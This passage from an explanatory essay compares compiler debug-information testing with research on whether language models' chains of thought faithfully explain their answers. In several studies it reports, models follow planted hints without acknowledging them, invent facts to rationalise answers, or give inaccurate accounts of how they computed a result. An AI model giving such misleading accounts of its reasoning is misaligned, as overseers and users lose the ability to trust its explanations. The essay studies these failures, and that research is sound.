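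The tables were nevertheless mostly right. Bastian and colleagues wrote a tool that derives an unwinding table from the machine code alone, and compared its results with the compilers' tables for randomly generated programs. The results matched in all 300 tests of GCC and in 295 of 300 tests of Clang. Clang's tables were incorrect in three of the other five. By contrast, in Assaiante and Di Luna's tests of variable information, Clang broke a single rule at 885 places in 1,000 programs.

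Dependence explains at most part of this difference, because the two tests count different things and unwinding tables are much easier to get right. Everything in the tables follows from the machine code and the conventions for calling functions, so a tool can check them without knowing what the source program means. Bastian and colleagues' other tool does this by running a program one instruction at a time, keeping its own list of return addresses and comparing each with the result of the table's formula. No such check exists for the value of `l` in LLVM bug 43893, because the intended value cannot be determined from the machine code.

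### Debug information must not change the program

For ordinary debug information, compiler developers enforce the opposite of dependence. Switching it on should leave the machine code exactly as it was. Wang, Tian and colleagues, in *Compilation Consistency Modulo Debug Information*, state the rule formally. A compiler C takes a program p, a set of optimisation options o and a debug setting g, and returns instructions i and debug information d:

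C(p, o, g) = (i, d)

For any p and o, every choice of g must give the same i.

The rule matters because companies often release programs without debug information. In one measurement by Wang and colleagues, including it at the highest level increased LLVM's own compiled files from about 3 to 99 gigabytes. When a released program crashes, its developers rebuild it with debug information and use the second build to interpret the memory saved at the crash. If the two builds have different instructions, the debugger may misread that memory, or the bug may not appear in the second build.

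In the worst case, debug information can break a working program. GCC 4.9.0 compiled the Linux kernel correctly without debug information but incorrectly with it. The debug records caused an error in the pass that reorders instructions, and the resulting code saved a variable to the stack before setting up the space for it.

Wang and colleagues built Dfusor, a tool to find violations of the rule. It starts with a small, usually random C program and rewrites it to need more complicated debug information. For example, it splits expressions into several statements with new variables, assigns false file names and line numbers, and adds instructions that change how the compiler optimises particular functions. It then compiles the result with and without debug information and compares the machine code, and any difference is a bug. The program never has to run, so nobody needs to know its correct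 output.

Over ten months of intermittent testing, Dfusor found 23 bugs, 9 in GCC and 14 in Clang. Developers had fixed 18 and confirmed three more by the time of the paper. Wang and colleagues studied 11 of the fixes, six of which corrected an optimisation pass that had failed to ignore debug records. One Clang pass checked whether the instruction computing a loop's condition was next to the branch that used it. With debug information on, a debug record sat between the two, and the pass counted it as an instruction.

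The rule is sensible, but it removes one source of pressure to keep variable records accurate. A wrong variable record can't make the program misbehave, so users will never complain of misbehaviour caused by one. Unwinding tables do get this feedback, at least for the rows the program reads when handling exceptions.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A chain of thought would fail Dfusor's test by design, because it can change the answer. It is therefore closer in principle to an unwinding table than to a variable record, but only if the model uses the steps it writes.

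Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several of the standard tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each.

The truncation test cuts the text after each sentence and makes the model answer straight away. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence of five, the other four probably didn't determine it.

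In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct text multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. After the other model changed 24% to 20%, the text arrived at 6%. This was not among the options, and the original model chose 4.67%, so changing the text changed the answer.

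Lanham and colleagues summarised each test with a score that is 0 if the answer never changes, wherever they cut or altered the text, and rises as the answer depends on more of it. Four of the eight tasks show the range:

| Task | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
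| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On LogiQA, it often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the beginning of the written reasoning, let the original model continue from there, and found similar accuracy. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy over having no text, so its benefit did not come merely from extra time to compute.

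The model is old and its chains of thought were short, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Newer models write far more, and much of it seems to have little effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that only a small subset of steps influenced the answer on common reasoning tests, and that these steps were often interleaved with decorative ones that did not. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with its extended "thinking" mode on and off. Steps that changed the likely outcome were substantially more common with the mode off, when the model wrote dozens of steps instead of hundreds.

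### Removing knowledge instead of text

A test that edits the text may wrongly count a sentence as irrelevant. If a researcher deletes "Dallas is in Texas", the model can still retrieve the fact from its weights and use it to give the same answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to remove the knowledge itself. They split a chain of thought into sentences and, for each sentence, trained a separate copy of the model to make that sentence less likely. They then asked each copy to answer without a chain of thought. If the answer changed, they counted the sentence as a faithful account of something the model had used. A softer score measures how far the probability of the original answer fell.

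Such training could damage the model in general, so the researchers asked each altered copy 20 other questions from the same dataset. For Llama 3 8B, an average of at least 95% of these answers stayed the same on each of the four datasets, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 63.9 to 63.8. The training made the target sentences between 21% and 48% less likely, so it mostly weakened the knowledge rather than erasing it.

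Tutek and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an unchanged answer doesn't prove the explanation false. The training may have missed the relevant knowledge, or the model may have had another route to the answer, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In a separate study, people did not find the steps that mattered most by this test plausible as explanations, so a reader's sense of which sentence matters is a poor guide.

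Zaman and Srivastava applied the method to explanations that had failed a hint test. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations they could examine contained a sentence whose removal changed the answer. The rates for Gemma 3 4B were consistently lower.

The test is also limited to cases where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, since otherwise there is no common answer to disturb. It can show that the text matches knowledge behind the model's direct answer, but not that the model needed the text.

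### Removing shared concepts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, intervene on activations instead of weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features like those in Lindsey and colleagues' graphs. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model for a direct answer and record which features are active as it gives the answer.
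2. Let the model write a chain of thought, and record the features at the same point.
3. Find the features that are active both times.
4. Subtract these shared features from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

The fall, Δp, is the probability before the subtraction minus the probability after it. They tested five models on four datasets. Averaged over the layers, two of the models gave these results:

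| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were not shared had almost no effect, so the drop did not come from just disturbing the model. The number of shared features only weakly predicted the size of the effect, since cases with above-median overlap were only about 8% more likely than cases overall to show an above-median effect. Some shared features were probably specific to the multiple-choice format. When the researchers left out those that appeared on nearly every question, 87% of the effect remained on average, but only 30% for Llama on LogiQA.

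These results are hard to reconcile with the truncation test if both measure faithfulness. Both studies used ARC Easy, OpenbookQA and LogiQA, but their results rank the three in opposite orders. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended least on the text for ARC Easy and most for LogiQA, while Δp was highest for ARC Easy and lowest for LogiQA in all five models. Lanham and colleagues also found less faithful reasoning in larger models on most tasks, whereas Δp was generally higher in the larger of two related models.

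The likely explanation is that Δp measures how strongly the direct answer relies on concepts that are also active after the chain of thought. When a question is easy for a model, the answer starts with a high probability, which can therefore fall further, and depends little on the text. Like the unlearning test, the Δp test covers only cases where the two answers agree. Wang and colleagues do not claim to settle what faithfulness is, and they regard the tests as complementary. For Llama on LogiQA, Δp had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the text-editing tests and 0.25 with the unlearning test.

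They also found that features with a strong effect do not always appear in the text. In one logic problem about Chinese folk art, the shared features included one for exam-style passages translated from Chinese. Such a feature may help the model process the question, but few people would list it among their reasons.

### Working and later accounts

All these tests concern text that a model writes before its answer. Claude claimed to have carried the 1 only after giving its answer, so the correct sum, like the output of a program with variable records, did not depend on whether the claim was true. The claim can still affect later answers. For example, if the user asks for another sum, the model might follow the method it has just described.

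A chain of thought can contain both kinds of text. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated the probability of the answer after each step of reasoning. In several families of models, this probability usually settled well before the end, often in a single step, and later steps left it unchanged. Stopping the models at this point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found a more gradual pattern in wrong answers from a thinking model, so the boundary may not always be sharp.

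Text after such a boundary comes before the printed answer but is more like an account given afterwards. More generally, Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it, and that reasoning a model didn't need may still be accurate.

### Text that matters and still misleads

Even when a model's answer depends on the text it writes, that text can be a bad explanation. Suppose a company asks a model to choose between two suppliers, A and B, and the prompt mentions that the director prefers A. The model writes that A delivers faster, recommends A and never mentions the director.

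A researcher collects one chain of thought written with the director's remark in the prompt and another written without it. She then combines each text with each prompt and measures how often the model recommends A:

| | Text written without the remark | Text written with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the remark | 30% | 60% |
| Prompt with the remark | 50% | 80% |

Changing only the text raises the figure from 30% to 60%, so the text has a large influence. Changing only the prompt raises it from 30% to 50%, so the remark also adds 20 percentage points without acting through the text. If the researcher then changes A's delivery time in the text from 5 days to 15, and recommendations of A fall from 80% to 40%, the text also passes the mistake test.

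A reader would still be wrong to think that the model recommended A because of its delivery time. The director's remark accounts for the 20 points that bypass the text, and also for the 30 that pass through it, because the remark led the model to write an argument for A. If the researcher swaps the two delivery times in the original prompt and reruns the model, it writes that A is cheaper and recommends A 78% of the time. The delivery argument affected the first answer, but without it the model would have written another.

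Both routes occur in real models. Zaman and Srivastava measured each one by changing only the prompt or only the text, using hints that the text did not mention. Generally, the route that bypassed the text was stronger when a block of metadata gave the answer, and the route through the text was stronger when black squares marked it. They also found that the text could influence the answer by making the other options less likely, which a reader looking for arguments for the chosen answer might overlook.

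The comparison with unwinding tables fails here. A formula in an unwinding table has to be true to be useful, because the return address is in one place and a program that looks for it anywhere else will usually fail. A chain of thought is useful in training whenever it leads to an answer that scores well. If the company is happy with supplier A, the arguments about price and delivery work equally well, and neither has to mention the director.

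## Comparing an explanation with a reference run

In the supplier example, the researcher discovered the influence of the director's remark by running the model again without it. The second run is a reference run, which is either trusted or differs from the first in one known way. Compiler researchers usually have a trusted reference, the unoptimised build. They can find faults by comparing it with the optimised build, a method called differential testing, without working out the right values by hand. Researchers who study language models have no trusted version of the model, so they change one thing about the input and see what changes in the result.

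### One variable at one line

Li and colleagues reduced a debugging session to its simplest form, in which the debugger pauses at one line, prints one variable and quits. They call the debug information correct for a line s and a variable v if

DBG(P′, s, v) = PRINT(P, s, v)

The left side is the value the debugger shows in the optimised program P′. The right side is the value the program prints when compiled without optimisation and with a print statement added at line s. The reference value therefore doesn't depend on debug information, even from the unoptimised build.

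Most combinations of line and variable are harder to test than this suggests, as four lines from one of their programs show:

```c
4  --b;
5  c = 2;
6  if (a)
7      b = 0;
```

The debugger cannot pause at line 5 of the optimised build, because the optimiser left no instruction there. Li and colleagues' tool therefore inserts a call to a function named `opt_me_not()` just before `c = 2`. The function's code is in a separate file, so the compiler cannot tell what the call does and has to keep it. The debugger can then pause at the call and print `b`. It should not print `c`, which has no value yet. To rule out such cases, the tool first adds the print statement to a copy of the program, runs the copy, and checks for operations whose result C leaves undefined.

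This method revealed 47 confirmed bugs, 21 from tests of GCC and 26 from tests of LLVM. Developers had fixed 11 of them by the time of the paper. For 29 of the 47 bugs, the test needed an inserted call. Six of the LLVM bugs were in the debugger's code for reading DWARF, so a debugger can show a wrong value even when the compiler's record is correct.

The inserted call may prevent some optimisations, so the tool may test a slightly different program from the original. Li and colleagues also assume that the line table is correct, and they accept "optimised out" as an answer, so a compiler that recorded no variables would pass. They argue that developers generally delete debug information only when they can't provide anything reliable. Assaiante and Di Luna's later work suggests that this is too generous, since many of the gaps they found were oversights.

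### Four rules for a whole run

Di Luna, Italiano and colleagues (2020), in *Who's Debugging the Debuggers?*, dropped the assumption about the line table. Their tool, Debug², steps through both builds from start to finish. At each step it records the source line, the visible variables with their values, and the functions in the backtrace. It then compares the two records, called traces, using four rules:

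| Invariant | What the optimised trace must not contain |
|---|---|
| Lines | A line that the unoptimised trace never reaches |
| Backtrace | A function in the backtrace that the unoptimised trace never shows there for the same line |
| Scope | A variable that is visible at a line where the unoptimised trace does not show it |
| Parameters | A value of a function's parameter that the unoptimised trace never shows |

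If L(opt) and L(unopt) are the sets of lines in the two traces, the line invariant is

L(opt) ⊆ L(unopt) ∪ {⊥}

where ⊥ stands for a step with no source line. In one program that broke this rule, a function returns `c` if a condition holds and 0 otherwise, with `c` on line 4 and 0 on line 5. The condition is false when the program runs, so the unoptimised build never reaches line 4. In Clang's optimised build, the debugger stopped there anyway. If Clang had dropped the line number instead, the step would have counted as ⊥ and the program would have passed.

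Di Luna and colleagues ran 1,000 random programs through the version of LLVM from early April 2020, and again through a version from late June that included fixes for 14 of the bugs they had reported:

| Invariant | Violations in April | Violations in June |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 31 | 6 |
| Backtrace | 9 | 0 |
| Scope | 755 | 0 |
| Parameters | 1,161 | 1 |
| Total | 1,956 | 7 |

The drop is good evidence that a violation usually comes from a real bug, but it doesn't show that there were nearly 2,000 bugs, because three bugs caused 1,941 of the violations. The researchers reported 23 bugs in LLVM's tools, of which 16 were in the Clang compiler and 7 in the LLDB debugger. All 11 bugs that broke the line rule were in Clang, while three of the four that broke the backtrace rule were in LLDB, which is mostly responsible for building backtraces.

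In another experiment, they tested 7,500 programs at each optimisation level:

| Level | Line violations | Parameter violations |
|---|---|---|
| `-O1` (light) | 54 | 2 |
| `-O2` | 3 | 114 |
| `-O3` (heavy) | 4 | 135 |

The line column shows fewer violations at heavier optimisation levels, but this doesn't necessarily mean the debug information is better. Di Luna and colleagues think the likely reason is that heavier optimisation drops more line information, which leaves less of it to be wrong. They suspect that parameter violations rise because the heavier levels optimise across function boundaries.

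The rules are also weak because they compare sets collected over a whole run. In LLVM bug 43893, the debugger showed −8 for `l` instead of −1. Even if `l` had been a parameter, the parameter rule would have missed this, because the unoptimised build correctly shows −8 one line earlier. The rules also cannot find a fault that appears in both traces.

Some violations also raise the question of whether a debugger should show the truthful or the expected view. In one case, Clang had moved part of a loop so that the processor executed an instruction from line 2 before it was clear whether the result would be needed. The result wasn't needed, and the unoptimised build never reached line 2. A debugger that stopped there accurately showed what the processor was executing. Clang's developers still decided that it was a bug, in effect choosing the expected view.

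### Call trees

An empty backtrace satisfies the backtrace rule. Stinnett and Kell point out that a backtrace with the right functions in reverse order also passes, as does one from a different moment when the program was at the same line. They therefore compare dynamic call trees, which record every call and return in a run and show which function made each call.

It would be too strict to require the two trees to be identical. In the video program FFmpeg, one function calls `frame_samples` twice. If the optimiser can tell that the second call would return the same number as the first, it makes only one call, and the debugger then shows only one. A developer may find this confusing, but reporting it to the compiler's authors would achieve little, because they have no agreed way to describe the missing call in DWARF. Stinnett and Kell therefore separate differences that come from the format,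 or from how compilers customarily use it, from those that a compiler could avoid today:

| Difference between the trees | Cause | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Two calls merged into one | Format or custom | Compilers do not customarily describe a call they removed |
| `printf` replaced by the faster `puts` | Format or custom | DWARF has no obvious feature for substitutions |
| Line number lost when two branches come to share one call | Format | The line table cannot depend on which branch ran |
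| No record of a tail call, a call that ends a function and that the compiler turned into a jump | Compiler | DWARF can already describe tail calls |

They argue that every loss is avoidable in principle. At the extreme, the debug information could include a complete copy of the unoptimised program, which the debugger would run on the same input. "Format limit" therefore refers to information that today's DWARF can't express, even if it could in principle be recovered another way.

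The classification requires judgement. Stinnett and Kell treat a line number that moves by up to three lines as harmless and a larger move as a fault, a threshold they call arbitrary but workable. Inlining, in which the compiler copies a function's instructions into its caller, is harder to classify. Suppose function A calls function B, the compiler inlines B, and six consecutive instructions belong to A, B, B, A, B and A. The debug information does not show whether the program called B twice, or called it once and the compiler mixed B's instructions with A's.

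To keep such cases from dominating the results, the researchers group the inlined calls from each place in the source before comparing the trees. Merging each group into a single call would have hidden a real LLVM bug in which one call appeared to be several. Any tolerance for expected differences may hide some faults.

They reported four bugs, three in LLVM and one in GCC, and developers had confirmed three of them by the time of the paper. Most of the differences they found came from the format or from convention. In one case, the reference was less accurate than the optimised build. Without optimisation, Clang had added a call to the library function `memset` that the programmer never wrote, and the optimised build didn't contain it. The comparison would have missed the extra call if both builds had contained it.

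### Running a model with and without a hint

Hint tests apply a similar method to language models. In the reference run, the model answers the same question without the hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added, the comparison identifies only one influence that a complete explanation would include. It does not provide a correct explanation to compare with the model's own.

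Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using biased prompts, including some that suggested an answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint on two reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reported that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do, even after allowing for false positives.

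*Lie to Me* extends the experiment to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all favouring the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Two automated methods judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. One used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the other searched for telltale phrases and passed any text without them to a panel of three models.

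| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A block of metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
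| All cases | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint is either one of the least acknowledged of the five or the most acknowledged, depending on the method. This is probably because the phrase search accepts any text with words such as "professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model's reasoning can mention the professor but give other grounds for the answer. The method also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the phrase search and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%).

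(The sixth hint moved the favoured answer to option A. It changed few answers, and it added no text for the phrase search to find.)

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints it followed, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. *Lie to Me* suggests that its more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may all have contributed. A percentage from a hint experiment therefore depends on the wording of the hints and the method of judging as well as on the model.

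The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. A simpler keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Lie to Me* interprets this gap as models suppressing what they know. Some of the gap would exist without suppression, because a final answer is usually a short summary. Even so, someone who reads only a final answer that omits the hint won't learn about it.

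Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports that 11 models mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials with an ordinary prompt. This is much lower than the percentages above, but it is not comparable with them because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had less reason to mention it.

Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and they answered yes 99.4% of the time. This doesn't establish his conclusion that the models see the hints and choose not to report them, because the original prompt is still in a model's context when it answers the follow-up question. The model could find the hint by rereading the prompt, whether or not the hint had affected its first answer.

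When Mehta told models to look for hints and report them, they mentioned every hint in the main experiment, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. A high rate of acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the test also measures how often the model reports an influence that was absent.

### Correcting for answers that would have switched anyway

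Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 four-option questions twice, first without a hint and then with a hint that favours a wrong option the model did not choose the first time. With the hint, 40 answers switch to the favoured option, and the explanations for 10 of those 40 mention the hint. The simple rate of acknowledgement is 10/40, or 25%.

Models often choose their words partly at random, so some of these answers might have switched without a hint. To estimate how many, the researcher runs the 100 questions again without hints. This time 24 answers differ from the first run. If they are spread evenly over the three other options, 8 of them match the option the hint would have favoured. She can then estimate that the hint caused 40 − 8 = 32 of the switches, provided that the hint never made the model avoid the favoured option.

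She does not know which 32. This leaves a range of possible rates for the switches that the hint caused:

| Assumption about the 10 mentions | Rate among the 32 |
|---|---|
| None of them belongs to a chance switch | 10/32 = 31% |
| They are spread evenly over the 40 switches | 8/32 = 25% |
| Eight of them belong to chance switches | 2/32 = 6% |

In general, if S answers switch, C of them by chance, and M explanations mention the hint, the rate lies between (M − C)/(S − C) and M/(S − C), provided C ≤ M ≤ S − C. The lowest figure in the table is unlikely, since it requires the model to mention the hint every time the hint had no effect and almost never when it did. But the calculation shows that even a modest amount of chance switching makes the result uncertain.

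*Lie to Me* ran each question only once without a hint, using settings that make a model always choose the most probable token. Repeating such a run would usually produce the same answer, so it would show few answers changing by chance. But adding any sentence to the prompt might change a close decision. A better control for this design would be to add a sentence of similar length that favours none of the options.

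Researchers can also reduce the problem by choosing different questions. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and the hint always suggests a wrong answer. The questions are also open-ended, and when the answer is a number, a random change will rarely produce the number in the hint. However, this selection leaves out questions that the model already gets wrong, and a hint may work differently when the model has no correct answer to change.

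Compiler testers avoid this difficulty by testing programs that behave the same way every time. Debug² requires programs that take no input and involve no randomness, so one run of each build is enough. For a language model, the proper comparison is between two rates, each based on many responses.

### Two questions that cannot both have the answer yes

Hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from the influences in ordinary prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) avoids hints by asking models questions such as "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and then asking again with the two places swapped. Neither run is a trusted reference, but a model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong at least once.

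They built 7,400 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other. The model also had to favour yes or no across that whole group of questions, and its errors had to go in the same direction. These conditions filter out much of the random inconsistency.

Among the leading models of early 2025, rates ranged from about 3% to nearly 20%. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always answered yes whichever film the question put first, giving different release dates for the same film to support its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues interpret such cases as rationalisation, in which the model is already inclined to say yes and adjusts the facts to fit.

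The researchers acknowledge that the wording of the question might instead change which date the model recalls, and that this date might then determine the answer. If so, the chain of thought would describe the model's reasoning accurately, even though it was wrong about the film. They consider this explanation less likely, partly because they could detect the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began. Comparing the two answers could not have shown which explanation was right.

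Saying less also helped in this test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful on 3.2% of pairs with up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning, and on 7.4% (551 of 7,400) with up to 64,000. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the 1,024-token version often declined to answer for lack of information where the 64,000-token version invented reasons for yes or no. This can explain only part of the difference, because the 1,024-token version declined at least once on just 104 of those 551 pairs.

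### Predicting the answer to a changed question

An explanation should help its reader predict how the model will respond to other inputs. If a model's explanation for rejecting a loan is the applicant's low income, the reader will expect a higher income to improve the applicant's chances. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability, and they test it by asking someone to predict the model's answer to an altered input.

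*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test in two phases. Let x be the original input, y the model's answer, e its explanation and x′ the altered input. A predictor P, which may be a person or another model, makes two predictions:

- without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

The researcher then runs the model on x′ to see which predictions were right. The first phase is needed because a predictor can often guess the answer from x and y alone. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same design with human users and models as predictors.

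Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the comparison into a score:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 0.30. A score of 1 means that the predictor makes no mistakes with the explanations, and a negative score means that they make it less accurate.

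The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly descriptions of people from well-known datasets. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, and the predictor would guess how the model would judge a second patient who differs in age, chest pain or both. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. But for 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

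In one of these misleading cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and gave as its reason the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which a reader of the first explanation would have had no reason to expect.

A prediction test can also detect the fault in the supplier example, which the mistake test missed. A predictor who believed the model chose supplier A for its faster delivery would expect it to prefer B once the researcher swapped the delivery times in the prompt, and would be wrong 78% of the time.

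The result depends on which inputs the researcher alters. Mayne and colleagues use real cases that differ from the original in at most two recorded features. This keeps the altered questions realistic, but it also means that an influence missing from the dataset, such as a director's preference, never varies and so never counts against an explanation.

Prediction tests also provide little evidence about how the model reached its answer. Claude's claim that it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would lead a predictor to the right answer for 37 and 59. The more accurate account, with its two paths, would do no better. Neither explanation would improve the predictor's score, since the predictor can add without help.

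### Finding causes nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for influences by experiment instead of deciding in advance what to test. Their automated system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, mostly taken from real conversations, and picks out unexpected behaviour. Another model then proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt and collecting new responses.

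In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing this function:

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, claiming for example that it ended at 9. After the system renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this difference, so the original names apparently misled Gemma about what the code does.

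Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into a prediction test by writing claims that a particular edit will change the behaviour. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was 15 points or less. They leave out cases in between. They do not treat the system's written explanations as the truth, because an explanation can fit several experiments and still miss an important cause.

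The researchers then gave a predictor access to three tools that describe a model's activations. None of them improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. All three tools have helped uncover behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model, so that success may not carry over to natural influences.

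The same concern applies to hint tests. Hase and Potts trained models on prediction tests in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). According to Karvonen and colleagues, a method gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

Karvonen and colleagues disagree with Mayne and colleagues about whether a model has information about itself that other models lack. Mayne and colleagues infer that it does, because a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on identical data about one of them, and both predicted that model's behaviour equally well.

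These results may be compatible. A model that gives heavy weight to a patient's age may also tend to write about age, because the same training shaped both tendencies. Its explanation would then fit its later decisions better than another model's explanation would, even if the model had not examined its own computation. Mayne and colleagues' comparison does not rule this out.

### Which checks carry over

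Several of the compiler checks have counterparts for a model's explanations. The ones below are inferences from comparing the two fields, and the compiler researchers do not propose them:

| Check on debug information | Counterpart for an explanation | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter has no value that the reference run never shows | Figures taken from the prompt match the prompt | The prompt |
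| No variable is visible out of scope | The model cites no file that it had not yet opened | A log of what the model read |
| The debugger visits no line that the reference run never reaches | The model reports no hint when there was none | A run without the hint |
| The call trees match, apart from known limits of the format | The steps in the text match those in the computation, apart from acceptable simplifications | Knowledge of the internals |
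| The debugger shows the value the program prints | The stated reason is the real one | A trusted account of the reason |

The first two checks take little compute and need no second run. If the prompt gives supplier A's delivery time as 5 days and the chain of thought says 3, a simple program could find the error. But a chain of thought that quoted every figure correctly would pass even if it left out the director. The third check is the control that Mehta ran. Every hint experiment should include it, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always claiming to have noticed a hint.

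The last two checks matter most for faithfulness, and they are the ones limited by the lack of a trusted reference. An earlier version of the same model, from before reinforcement learning, is a weaker reference than an unoptimised build. Compiling without optimisation has to preserve the program's results, while an earlier model often gives different answers and may reach the same answer in a different way. So if the two models give different explanations, both explanations may be correct.

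Stinnett and Kell's distinction between format limits and compiler faults is also difficult to apply to language-model explanations. They can consult the DWARF standard to see what a compiler could have recorded. English can express almost any influence on an answer, so an omission can rarely be blamed on the format. The omission might be excusable if the model had no way to detect the influence, but no standard lists which influences a model can detect.

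When two builds of a program give different values for the variable `l`, the source code shows which is right. When a model's explanations differ between two runs, its reasoning may really have changed. When the explanations agree, the same weights may have produced the same mistake twice. For example, Claude could wrongly say that it carried the 1 every time someone asked it to explain a sum, and comparing those explanations would not reveal the mistake.

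## Planting facts whose truth is known

A researcher who has no trusted reference can plant a fact in the computation. Because she knows the fact is there, she can check whether the explanation reports it. Compiler developers plant line numbers and variables in programs. In language models, researchers have planted concepts in the activations and preferences in the weights, neither of which appear in the text the model reads. A hint in a prompt is also a planted fact, but the model can find it by rereading the prompt.

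### A line number for every instruction

LLVM does this with a pair of passes that run before and after the pass under test. The first, `debugify`, gives every instruction its own line number, counting up from 1, and adds a variable record wherever it can. These line numbers don't refer to a real source file. The second, `check-debugify`, reports any of the lines and variables that are missing.

The example in LLVM's guide is a function that receives an address `x` and stores the number 10 there. Without optimisation it has five instructions:

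| Planted line | Instruction | Planted variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a place in memory for `x` | Variable 1, the address of that place |
| 2 | Store `x` in that place | None |
| 3 | Load `x` back | Variable 2, the loaded copy of `x` |
| 4 | Store 10 at the address in the copy | None |
| 5 | Return | None |

The tool also records the totals, five lines and two variables.

Suppose the pass under test makes the function use `x` directly and deletes the first three instructions. Lines 1, 2 and 3 disappear, along with variable 1, which described a place that no longer exists. None of these four losses is a fault. Variable 2 can survive if the pass redirects its record to `x`, because its value is `x` and the function still has it. If variable 2 is missing too, the pass has lost something it could have kept. Someone still has to check whether each loss was avoidable.

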